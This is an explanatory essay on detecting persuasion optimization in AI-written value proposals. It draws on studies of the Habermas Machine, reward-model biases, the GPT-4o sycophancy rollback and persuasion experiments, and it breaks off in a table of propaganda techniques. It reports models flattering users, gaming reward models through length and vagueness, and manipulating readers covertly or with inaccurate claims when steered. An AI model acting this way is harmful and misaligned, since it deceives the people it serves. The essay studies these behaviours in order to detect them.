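# Detecting persuasion optimization in AI-written value proposals from flattery, emotional appeals, vagueness and propaganda techniques

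## Value proposals, persuasion optimization and what a marker can show

A value proposal is a text that sets out values or principles for people to endorse, for instance as guidance for an AI system. Developers can use such a text directly in training. Constitutional AI, for example, fine-tunes a language model to follow a written list of ethical principles called a constitution, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) extends the method to principles drawn from public input.

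Language models also write some of the material that people judge in these processes. In the study *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), participants voted on whether one value was wiser than another. They found this hard to judge in the abstract, so the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about a person moving from one value to the other, and participants judged whether the person seemed to have become wiser. The researchers shaped the stories to suggest that the person had. A more slanted story could presumably have biased the vote.

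Persuasion optimization means training or prompting a model, or selecting among its texts, so that more readers accept what it writes, whatever the merits of the content. It can happen without any intent to deceive. Approval is easier to count than merit, so developers who want to improve a drafting system often train it on votes, ratings or rankings. A rhetorical marker is a countable feature of wording, such as praise of the reader or an appeal to fear, that may hint at persuasion optimization. Researchers have studied such markers mainly in news, political persuasion and chatbot advice, and very little in value proposals.

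### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, is a well-documented system that writes statements for a group to endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. The questions concerned public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, so the statements are similar to value proposals but not quite the same.

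In each round, about five people privately write a short paragraph, averaging 65 words, that gives an opinion and usually a reason for it. A generative model then writes sixteen candidate statements based on all the opinions. The model is a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which the team had fine-tuned on group statements that earlier participants rated highly.

A reward model (a model that predicts which text people will prefer) then scores the candidates. This much smaller Chinchilla model predicts how much each member of the group would agree with a candidate, given the opinion that person wrote. The team trained it on rankings by earlier participants, broken down into pairs, using the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If two statements have rewards a and b for some person, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal rewards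 give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to make these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The system then simulates an election. It sorts each member's predicted rewards into a ranking of the sixteen candidates and counts the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares candidates in pairs. If the pairwise results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the rule compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its weakest victory. Near-identical candidates do not split the vote under this rule, which matters when one model has written all of them.

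The system repeats the procedure to produce several winners, which the participants then rate and rank in the first human vote. Each participant privately writes a critique of the top statement, and the system generates revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and that statement. The group ranks the revisions and finally chooses between the top initial statement and the top revised one.

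Pressure to win approval enters at nearly every stage. The generative model was trained on highly rated statements, the reward model was trained to predict agreement, and the simulated election keeps one candidate out of sixteen. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the election contributed most to the high endorsement. This makes optimization harder to detect in the prose, since a text picked from many ordinary drafts may show little sign of the selection.

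Participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, even though the mediators could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more after length was controlled for. In the final choice between the initial and revised statements, participants chose the revised one 64% to 68% of the time. Groups also became less evenly divided on the issues, with the gap between the two sides' shares widening by about eight percentage points on average. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change.

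None of this is evidence of manipulation. Tessler and colleagues built the system to find common ground, and looking for wording that everyone can accept is part of a mediator's job. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Outside raters judged them clearer, more informative and less illogical than the human ones. The revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.36, above the minority's 29% share of the group. The team also found no evidence that statements slanted towards one side pulled groups towards that side. These results count in the system's favour, though they concern fairness and quality and bear only indirectly on flattery or emotional pressure.

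Tessler and colleagues, who built the Habermas Machine, warned in 2026 that optimizing for endorsement in very large groups might produce "short, bland statements". Blandness may not increase support, however. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) found that the more ambiguous Habermas Machine statements drew less strong agreement and did not win over opponents. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, gathers arguments that seeking agreement can yield a shallow consensus and that endorsement alone is a poor measure of deliberation, and proposes that people ratify the final text and hold a veto over it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, would let such outputs guide a public's reflection but never bind it. On that view, a skewed draft does limited damage because endorsing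 it does not by itself decide anything.

Newer designs change who drafts the candidate statements, but the statements still compete for endorsement. In *Habermolt* (2026), each participant's AI agent, rather than a central model, may submit a candidate statement. All the agents then rank the pool, and a Schulze count again combines the rankings.

### Persuasive, manipulative and optimized

Someone who calls a draft "manipulative" may mean that it persuades, that it uses manipulative cues, or that somebody optimized it for acceptance. Each claim needs different evidence. Testing whether a text persuades requires measuring readers' views before and after they read it, and comparing the results with those of people who read something else. A careful reader can point to manipulative cues in the wording. Optimization concerns how the text was produced, so the direct evidence for it is a record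 of the drafting. Without that record, one can compare the text with control drafts, which are texts on the same question from the same or a similar model, written without any pressure to win approval.

The claim about cues depends on a distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the case survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. These definitions build on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024),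 which acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice because so many exchanges mix them.

Philosophers have not agreed either on what separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each family leaves out some cases. Requiring manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging and guilt trips, because the target usually sees what is going on, and requiring trickery excludes plain peer pressure.

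One difficulty for anyone reading a value proposal is that an appeal to emotion need not be manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body appeal to emotion, as does an invitation to imagine oneself on the receiving end of an action, yet few people would call either a trick. One version of the trickery account handles such cases by asking whether the emotion suits the situation, so it accepts appeals to fear of a real danger but not attempts to stir up fear of a remote one. Another difficulty is that a text can manipulate readers with only true statements, through its choice of which ones to present. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% fatality rate, and a list of suspicious phrases would not catch a surgeon who exploits this.

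"Manipulative cue" is therefore a working label for markers that work by bypassing the reader's reasoning, such as guilt, false urgency or social pressure. Whether a particular phrase does this depends on its context, so any count of cues is uncertain too.

Cues and persuasion can be separated in experiments as well as in definitions. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who either discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read static cards. In both chat conditions, the model had the covert goal of moving the person towards one option, and in one of them it was also told to use specific manipulative cues. A second model then searched the public policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue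 in 30.3% of responses with the instruction to use cues and in 8.8% without it.

On public policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the version with over three times as many cue-laden responses was not significantly more effective than the other. In finance, the explicit instructions helped on one of the four measures. People changed their views less in the intended direction in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that disparaged an out-group. These last two results are correlations and were not corrected for the number of tests, so they cannot show that appeals to guilt make a conversation less persuasive. The results also come from live chat, where people can argue back, unlike readers of a written proposal. Still, they don't support the assumption that a text full of cues must be effective.

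### One proposal in three wordings

An invented example illustrates the differences. Three drafts propose how an AI system should handle painful truths.

- PLAIN: "An AI system should tell a user a painful truth when asked directly, even if the user will be distressed."
- MARKED: "Thoughtful people like you already know that AI must honour human dignity. Only a future guided by truth and compassion can protect our children."
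- QUIET: "AI systems might balance honesty with kindness, with attention to context."

Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot whether an illness is terminal. Under PLAIN, the chatbot answers. A reader may find that cruel, but can see what to object to. MARKED praises the reader, treats the reader as already agreeing, mentions children, and presents only one future as acceptable. It doesn't settle how the chatbot should respond, because truth and compassion may call for different responses. QUIET does not flatter or frighten anyone, and it permits both a frank answer and a gentle deflection.

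A text can persuade without containing manipulative cues or having been optimized to persuade. For example, a model might write PLAIN on its first attempt, with no reward model and no selection, and several members of a hospital ethics committee might change their minds after reading it alongside evidence that patients who ask directly usually want to know.

A campaigner could write MARKED by hand and sincerely, in their organization's house style. Readers might dislike the phrase "people like you" and vote the proposal down. The text would then contain the cues even though it failed to persuade and nobody had tested its wording against anyone's approval.

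Suppose a developer generates sixteen drafts and uses a reward model to select the one it predicts most readers will accept. The model selects QUIET, but readers find the sentence empty and reject it. QUIET went through persuasion optimization in the full sense, yet it has no obvious cue and persuaded nobody.

The drafts' histories could also be swapped. QUIET might be a cautious first attempt, and PLAIN might have won a simulated election in a group that prizes candour. Reading MARKED is enough to establish that it flatters. To conclude that someone optimized it, one also needs to know how much more often optimized drafts flatter than control drafts do, which takes many drafts to measure.

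### Scoring a detector

Suppose someone collects 100 drafts optimized for approval and 100 control drafts, then runs a detector that flags any draft containing a manipulative cue. The counts below are invented. The second row is for a rule that flags every draft.

| Rule | Optimized, flagged | Control, flagged | Optimized, missed | Control, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
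| Cue detector | 60 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.667 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right. The cue detector raises 80 flags and 60 are correct, which gives 0.75. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 60 of the 100 optimized drafts. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write it directly in terms of the counts:

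F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP stands for true positives (optimized drafts that the detector flags), FP for false positives (control drafts that it flags) and FN for false negatives (optimized drafts that it misses). For the cue detector this is 120 / (120 + 20 + 40), or 0.667.

The rule that flags everything gets exactly the same score. To see why, let p be the share of true cases among n drafts. Flagging everything catches all pn true cases, wrongly flags the other (1 − p)n drafts and misses nothing, so

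F1 = 2pn / (2pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + p)

On balanced data, where p is 0.5, flagging every draft gives an F1 score of 0.667. That score falls to 0.18 when one draft in ten is a true case and rises to 0.95 when nine in ten are. An F1 score therefore means little without p. A detector that scores 0.60 on balanced data does worse by this measure than flagging every draft unread, but the same score would be a real achievement on data with one true case in ten.

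On balanced data, flagging every draft gives a higher F1 than tossing a coin for each one, which gives about 0.5. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a detector has no information and gives every draft the same score, its expected F1 rises with each additional flag. It therefore does best by flagging every draft, however rare the true cases are.

Their results also imply that an informative detector with accurate probabilities gets its best F1 by flagging every draft whose probability of being optimized is at least half of that best F1. If the best F1 is 0.667, the cutoff is one third, so a detector tuned this way will flag some drafts that it rates as twice as likely to be control drafts as optimized ones. That may be acceptable for choosing which drafts deserve a closer look, but it is a poor basis for an accusation.

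F1 also leaves out the 80 control drafts that the cue detector correctly passed, which is why it gives the two rules the same score. The AUROC includes them. It is the probability that a detector scores a random true case above a random false one, with a tie counting as half, so guessing gets 0.5. The table gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one optimized draft and one control draft. The cue detector flags only the optimized draft in 60 × 80 = 4,800 pairs, only the control draft in 40 × 20 = 800, and both or neither in the remaining 4,400. Its AUROC is (4,800 + 2,200) / 10,000, or 0.70. Flagging everything ties every pair and gets 0.5. A different mix of optimized and control drafts changes precision and F1 but not the AUROC, as long as the detector flags the same share of each kind.

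All these figures depend on what counts as a true case. Akbulut and colleagues checked their cue-finding model on 499 chatbot responses, using 5,401 annotations from crowdworkers and more from experts and their own team. High agreement in such a test would show that the model finds guilt and fear where people do, but not that it can identify optimized texts. Testing that requires drafts whose history is known.

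## What training for approval or persuasion does to wording

Optimization favors wording that earns a reward, so anyone choosing markers should first consider what the developers rewarded. A system trained on predicted approval may write quite differently from one trained to change minds.

### How a reward model's tastes reach the draft

Developers can train the drafting model to write texts that a reward model scores higher, or leave the drafting model unchanged and keep the highest-scoring of several drafts (best-of-N selection). The Habermas Machine's simulated election is a variant of best-of-N.

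Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what both methods do to a trait of the text. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a model against a reward model learned from people's choices. The training rewards high scores and penalizes drifting away from the original model. In the ideal case the result is a reweighting of the drafts that the original model would have written:

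new probability of a draft = original probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the draft's reward, β sets how strongly training favors high-reward drafts, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealized picture, training makes some drafts more common and others rarer, but adds none that the original model could not have produced.

Suppose one first draft in ten flatters the reader, and the reward model gives flattering drafts one point and all others zero. The share of flattering drafts then rises from 10% to 23% with β at 1, 45% with β at 2, and 69% with β at 3. In general, a trait spreads exactly when the average of e^(βr), where r is a draft's reward, is higher among drafts that have the trait than among drafts that lack it. When β is small, this amounts to comparing average rewards. When β is large, the few best-scoring drafts dominate the average, so a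 trait that usually lowers a draft's score can still spread if a handful of drafts with it score exceptionally well.

Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring draft, however small its lead. Suppose again that one draft in ten flatters, and that the scores of flattering drafts are spread evenly over the top half of the scale while the scores of the others are spread evenly over all of it. The best of sixteen drafts then flatters about 18% of the time, compared with 81% if every flattering draft outscored every non-flattering draft. In the first case, the optimized system flatters less than twice as often as the unoptimized one, so flattery in a single text is weak evidence of optimization.

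Optimization only amplifies biases that the reward model already has, and Shapira and colleagues traced those biases to the training data. If the people who compare answers tend to favour the ones that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement higher. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments and caused behaviour to drift in every configuration tested. The paper defines sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, but its mathematics applies to any measurable trait of a text, including vagueness or an appeal to fear.

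Models exploit length more often than any other feature of style, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), because padding an answer with repetition and empty phrases easily raises its score. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models show sycophancy, overconfidence and a bias toward the phrasing of particular model families. Because of this last bias, a text may score well merely for sounding like the model on which the reward model was built, so control drafts should come from the same drafting model as the suspect text wherever possible.

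### Testing one feature at a time

A reward model may score long answers higher because they often contain more, not because they are long. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, structure (meaning lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For a question about the benefits of exercise, for instance, a specific answer explains that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. The sycophantic version congratulates the user on an insightful question.

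To make a pair, GPT-4o wrote an ordinary answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers discarded the original and compared the two rewrites. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would be misleading, because rewriting also changes other things, such as rhythm or tidiness. The two rewrites share many of these side effects. This double rewrite comes from a protocol called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). It reduces the problem but does not remove it, since adding praise and deleting praise may have different side effects.

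Bharadwaj and colleagues then computed two numbers for each feature. For pair i, let m_i be 1 if the model prefers the version with the feature and 0 otherwise, and let h_i be the same for the majority of human judges. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ m_i

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m_i − h_i|

Skew is how often the model picks the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. A model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them. If a model prefers the vague answer in the first five of ten pairs and people prefer it in the last five, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

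The tests covered four open reward models, all trained on the same large preference dataset, and three language models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each feature had 100 pairs, with three human verdicts per pair. The table gives the averages for the reward models, and its last column shows the results after retraining.

| Feature | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it | Miscalibration | Change in miscalibration after retraining |
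|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | substantial | −3.4 points |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% | +4.7 points |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | −17.0 points |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% | +3.8 points |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% | −22.7 points |

The reward models favored length, jargon and vagueness far more than people did. On jargon, two judges with these preference rates who chose independently would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models agreed with people no more often than chance would predict. Lists were an exception, because people favored them too.

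The reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, or a little less, but the language-model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with a language model to save money could therefore get a drafter that flatters more than one trained on the readers' own ratings. The rewriting instructions asked for only mild agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how either kind of model responds to heavy praise.

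These results lend plausibility to the invented case of QUIET, which a reward model selected and readers rejected. A drafter can learn vague or flattering wording that actual readers dislike if its training rewards predicted approval rather than theirs.

The vagueness result needs some care, though. Three of the researchers served as the human judges for that feature, because the questions were about language processing research and needed expert knowledge, and they presumably knew what the study was about. People who ask technical questions also want details, whereas a statement of values has to be somewhat general. Reward models trained on ordinary chatbot data seem likely to favor broad claims in value proposals too, but the study didn't test that.

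Skew also only partly predicts what training will do. It measures how often a feature wins but not the margin, which the reweighting formula depends on. A feature that wins 61% of pairs by a small margin may spread less than one that wins 55% by a large margin.

### Where the bias comes from, and attempts to remove it

Part of the explanation lies in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the collection used to train the reward models. When only one answer had a list, human annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The models seem to have amplified these preferences. Across the five features on the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's.

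The researchers then tried to correct the models with more training data. They took pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer people rejected, and trained the reward models on the edited pairs. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

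Most of the gain was on vagueness and jargon. The 95% confidence intervals for the other three changes in miscalibration all include zero, so the small improvement on length and the small deteriorations on structure and sycophancy may be noise. If the deteriorations are real, the researchers' explanation is that the models did not overvalue lists or sycophancy to begin with, so training them to penalize these features overcorrected and moved their scores away from human preferences. The study tested only the reward model and did not train a drafter on the corrected scores to see how its prose changed.

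That gap matters because penalizing one feature can shift the training pressure to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model while deducting points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the deduction had caused the shift.

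Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test texts can show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it or gone too far. Finding out requires examining what the newly trained model writes and tracking several features at once. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to establish success. For someone judging a value proposal, a developer's assurance about one bias is therefore little evidence about the others. A system corrected for wordiness may write a short draft that still expresses unwarranted certainty because of training for approval or persuasion.

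### Flattery in a deployed system

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as praising users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Earlier that week, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's account is an early diagnosis of its own product, and the company did not publish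 an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The account fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and launched the model because the evaluations and the comparison test were positive. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began the rollback on 28 April.

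A team that drafts value proposals could make the same mistake. If it rewards approval in training and then checks the result with an approval vote, the vote has the same weakness as the training and may give a flattering draft high marks. A chatbot like ChatGPT can agree with each user's particular beliefs, while a value proposal written for many readers can only praise them in general terms or echo opinions they share. A system like the Habermas Machine, which reads every participant's opinion before it writes, falls between the two.

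### Training for measured changes of opinion

Getting readers to approve of a text is a different target from changing their minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on changing minds. Its three studies, run between December 2024 and May 2025, involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to move them towards that position, and then rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

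The researchers tried two ways of training for persuasion. First, they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. Second, they trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the system generated at least twelve candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is also best-of-N selection, but it selects for predicted belief change instead of approval.

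Selection added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point baseline effect of two open Llama models. Imitation added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. For commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, selection added only 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because these models give more uniform answers, so there is less variation to select from. The same could happen with value proposals, since selecting among sixteen near-identical drafts applies little optimization pressure.

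The researchers also assigned each conversation at random to one of eight prompts. The prompt to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that someone promoting a set of values might naturally choose, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing ties a position to the audience's own moral values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the other person's views.

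Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether information explained the pattern more widely by having GPT-4o count the checkable claims in over 91,000 conversations. Its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that led to more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted for information and fewer than 10 otherwise. The researchers estimated that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions.

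Selection by the reward model also raised the number of claims, but only by 1.15 per conversation in the Llama models. At 0.30 points per claim, that increase would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The 0.30 estimate comes from differences between prompts and may not apply exactly here, but the size of the remaining gain suggests that the selected replies also differed in some way other than the number of claims.

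The models' claims became less accurate. A fact-checking model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of human checkers, rated 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims as accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Using the reward model to select responses lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.22 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors look more like a by-product than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

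These results come from conversations, in which a model can answer each objection with a new fact. The same experiments also tested 200-word written messages, which are closer to value proposals. These messages moved opinions by 6.1 and 6.9 points, about three points less than conversations with the same models. The analysis of claims did not cover the messages, so it is an inference that a persuasive proposal would also be dense with facts. There may be fewer relevant facts to cite in a proposal about honesty or mercy than in one about housing policy.

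*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested only written texts, showing 835 people in the United States arguments on ten political questions. The arguments were generated by a small Llama model that the team had first trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. Further fine-tuning on persuasive arguments made its texts more effective, with a modest effect size of 0.30 standard deviations. A last stage of training, on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, added almost nothing.

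Dalmiere and colleagues found that imitation worked but training on preferences did not, whereas in the British study imitation failed and selection based on preferences worked. The models, data and formats differ too much to explain the difference. Dalmiere and colleagues used the same collection of arguments for both stages of persuasive training, which may have left little new to learn in the second. They did not analyse the wording.

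### Promoting one option over others

A value proposal often recommends one principle over its rivals, much as an advertisement recommends a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books first, and the rest talked with one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

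Of the people who used the search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the share was 26.8%, which was not a significant difference. It rose to 61.2% when the chatbot had instructions to promote those books. Adding a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label lowered it to 55.5%, but that drop was not significant.

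The chatbots' wording changed when they were instructed to persuade. Salvi and colleagues compared how each chatbot described sponsored and other books within the same conversation. Without a persuasive goal, the descriptions barely differed, as expected when sponsorship is random and the descriptions come from the catalogue. With the goal, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer and sounded much more confident. They were also 96 percentage points more likely to contain superlatives or emotional language, and 65 points more likely to link the book to the reader's tastes. Other books were 55 points more likely to receive caveats and warnings, and 42 points more likely to receive flat, perfunctory descriptions.

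People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about the alternatives or barely described them. Superlatives had no significant link with choosing a sponsored book, perhaps because nearly every sponsored description used them, so there was little variation to study. These results are only associations because the chatbots chose their own tactics, and they may have used more of them with customers who were easy to persuade.

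In another condition, the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent. Its wording became more even-handed. The difference in length shrank to 29 words, and the difference in perfunctory descriptions fell from 42 points to 8. Its success rate also fell, to 40.7%, but was still far above the rate for simple placement. Fewer participants noticed any bias (14.6%, compared with 22.3% under open promotion).

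Salvi and colleagues also found that descriptions of sponsored books used slightly less analytical language. This does not necessarily contradict the British result on facts, because the two studies measured different things. Salvi and colleagues scored style from the kinds of words in a text, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims that somebody could check. Choosing a novel is also largely a question of taste. Value proposals involve both taste and evidence, so it would be unwise to assume that optimization makes them either more or less analytical.

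A reader can make the same comparison within a value proposal by counting how many words it spends on the principle it favours and on each rival, and noting which principles come with caveats. The bookshop experiment assigned sponsorship at random, so lopsided treatment could not reflect the quality of the books. But a writer may have good reasons to think one principle better, and an honest argument for it will also be somewhat lopsided. The counts therefore need to be compared with those from control drafts that argue for the same principle.

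### Which markers to expect

The markers that first come to mind, praise and emotional appeals, cover only part of this evidence. Consider a fourth invented draft on painful truths, with invented figures:

- DENSE: "In three national surveys, most patients wanted their full prognosis. Hospitals that adopted open disclosure recorded fewer complaints. Doctors who softened bad news misjudged what patients had understood in four cases out of ten. An AI system should therefore tell users painful truths."

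Every sentence in DENSE could be true, and none of them flatters or frightens anyone, but it leaves out the patients who asked and wished they hadn't. The usual annotation schemes for propaganda techniques have no label for a long series of facts that all support one side, and rational persuasion also requires evidence. A high number of claims is therefore a reason to check their accuracy and look for omissions, not a sign of manipulation in itself.

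None of these experiments used value proposals, so each row of the table is a hypothesis about them. The table lists what to look for first when comparing a proposal with control drafts.

| What the developers rewarded or asked for | Markers to expect | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approval predicted by a reward model trained on people's choices | Length, jargon and vagueness beyond what readers like; lists, which readers like too | Bharadwaj and colleagues: chatbot answers |
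| Approval by a language model acting as judge | Flattery and agreement, vagueness, length | Bharadwaj and colleagues: chatbot answers |
| Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Praise, agreement, validation of doubts and anger | OpenAI: one ChatGPT update |
| Predicted approval, with points deducted for length | Short text, unwarranted confidence, more factual errors | Lamparth and colleagues: one small model |
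| Measured change of opinion | Many checkable facts for one side, more of them wrong | Hackenburg and colleagues: political conversations |
| Promotion of one option | Superlatives and detail for the favoured option; caveats or a bare mention for its rivals | Salvi and colleagues: book recommendations |

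## Finding propaganda techniques in a proposal

Chatbots instructed to promote certain books described them with superlatives and emotional language. Critics of propaganda have been naming devices like these since the 1930s. A propaganda technique is a device of this kind, named and defined so that annotators can identify it in a text. Researchers have labelled thousands of examples and trained detectors on them, so anyone judging a value proposal can use both the lists of techniques and the detectors. However, nearly all the examples come from news, political speeches and social media, where moral vocabulary serves a different purpose than in a value proposal.

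### From seven devices to 25 techniques

In *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937), the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American group of social scientists, educators and journalists, described seven devices: name calling, glittering generalities, transfer, testimonial, plain folks, card stacking and bandwagon. The Institute held that these devices fool people by appealing to emotion rather than reason.

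Glittering generalities matter most for value proposals. *The Iconography of Propaganda Analysis* defines the device as associating something with a virtue word so that people approve of it "without examining the evidence". By that definition, a virtue word is harmless unless it replaces that examination. The bulletin's examples of "virtue words", which Sproule (2001) quotes, include truth, freedom, honor, social justice and loyalty. The invented draft MARKED contains two of them.

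Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) found lists of seven to 69 propaganda techniques and settled on eighteen for *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*. Each technique had to occur in journalism, and annotators had to be able to recognize it from the text alone. The second condition ruled out card stacking, the one-sided selection of facts, because an annotator would have to look up what the writer had left out. They also dropped the separate label for glittering generalities, although their "loaded language" label covers both positive and negative emotional wording.

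The lists then grew again. A 2021 list for memes had 22 techniques, two of them for images only, and a 2023 list for news in six languages had 23. The organizers of a 2025 competition on Slavic languages added appeal to pity and false equivalence, which made 25. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) defines all 25. The list now includes "appeal to values", which gives weight to an idea by linking it to something the audience already sees as good, such as fairness, liberty or transparency. Almost every value proposal uses this technique, because its purpose is to make such links.

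A propaganda label describes a form of argument and doesn't prove that the writer did anything wrong. For example, Piskorski and colleagues illustrate "appeal to time", the claim that the moment for action has come, with a line from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech: "Now is the time to make real the promises of democracy."

### Techniques that could occur in a value proposal

The definitions below condense those of Da San Martino and colleagues and Piskorski and colleagues. The examples are invented.

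| Technique | Definition | Possible form in a value proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words with strong emotional force that sway the reader | "We reject the cold tyranny of rules." |
| Virtue words (appeal to values) | Support for an idea through its link to things the audience values | "Freedom itself demands this principle." |
| Flag-waving | Appeal to the pride or benefit of a nation or other group | "A people as tolerant as ours will choose this." |
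| Bandwagon (appeal to popularity) | The claim that an idea is right because everyone, or nearly everyone, accepts it | "No serious person doubts this any longer." |
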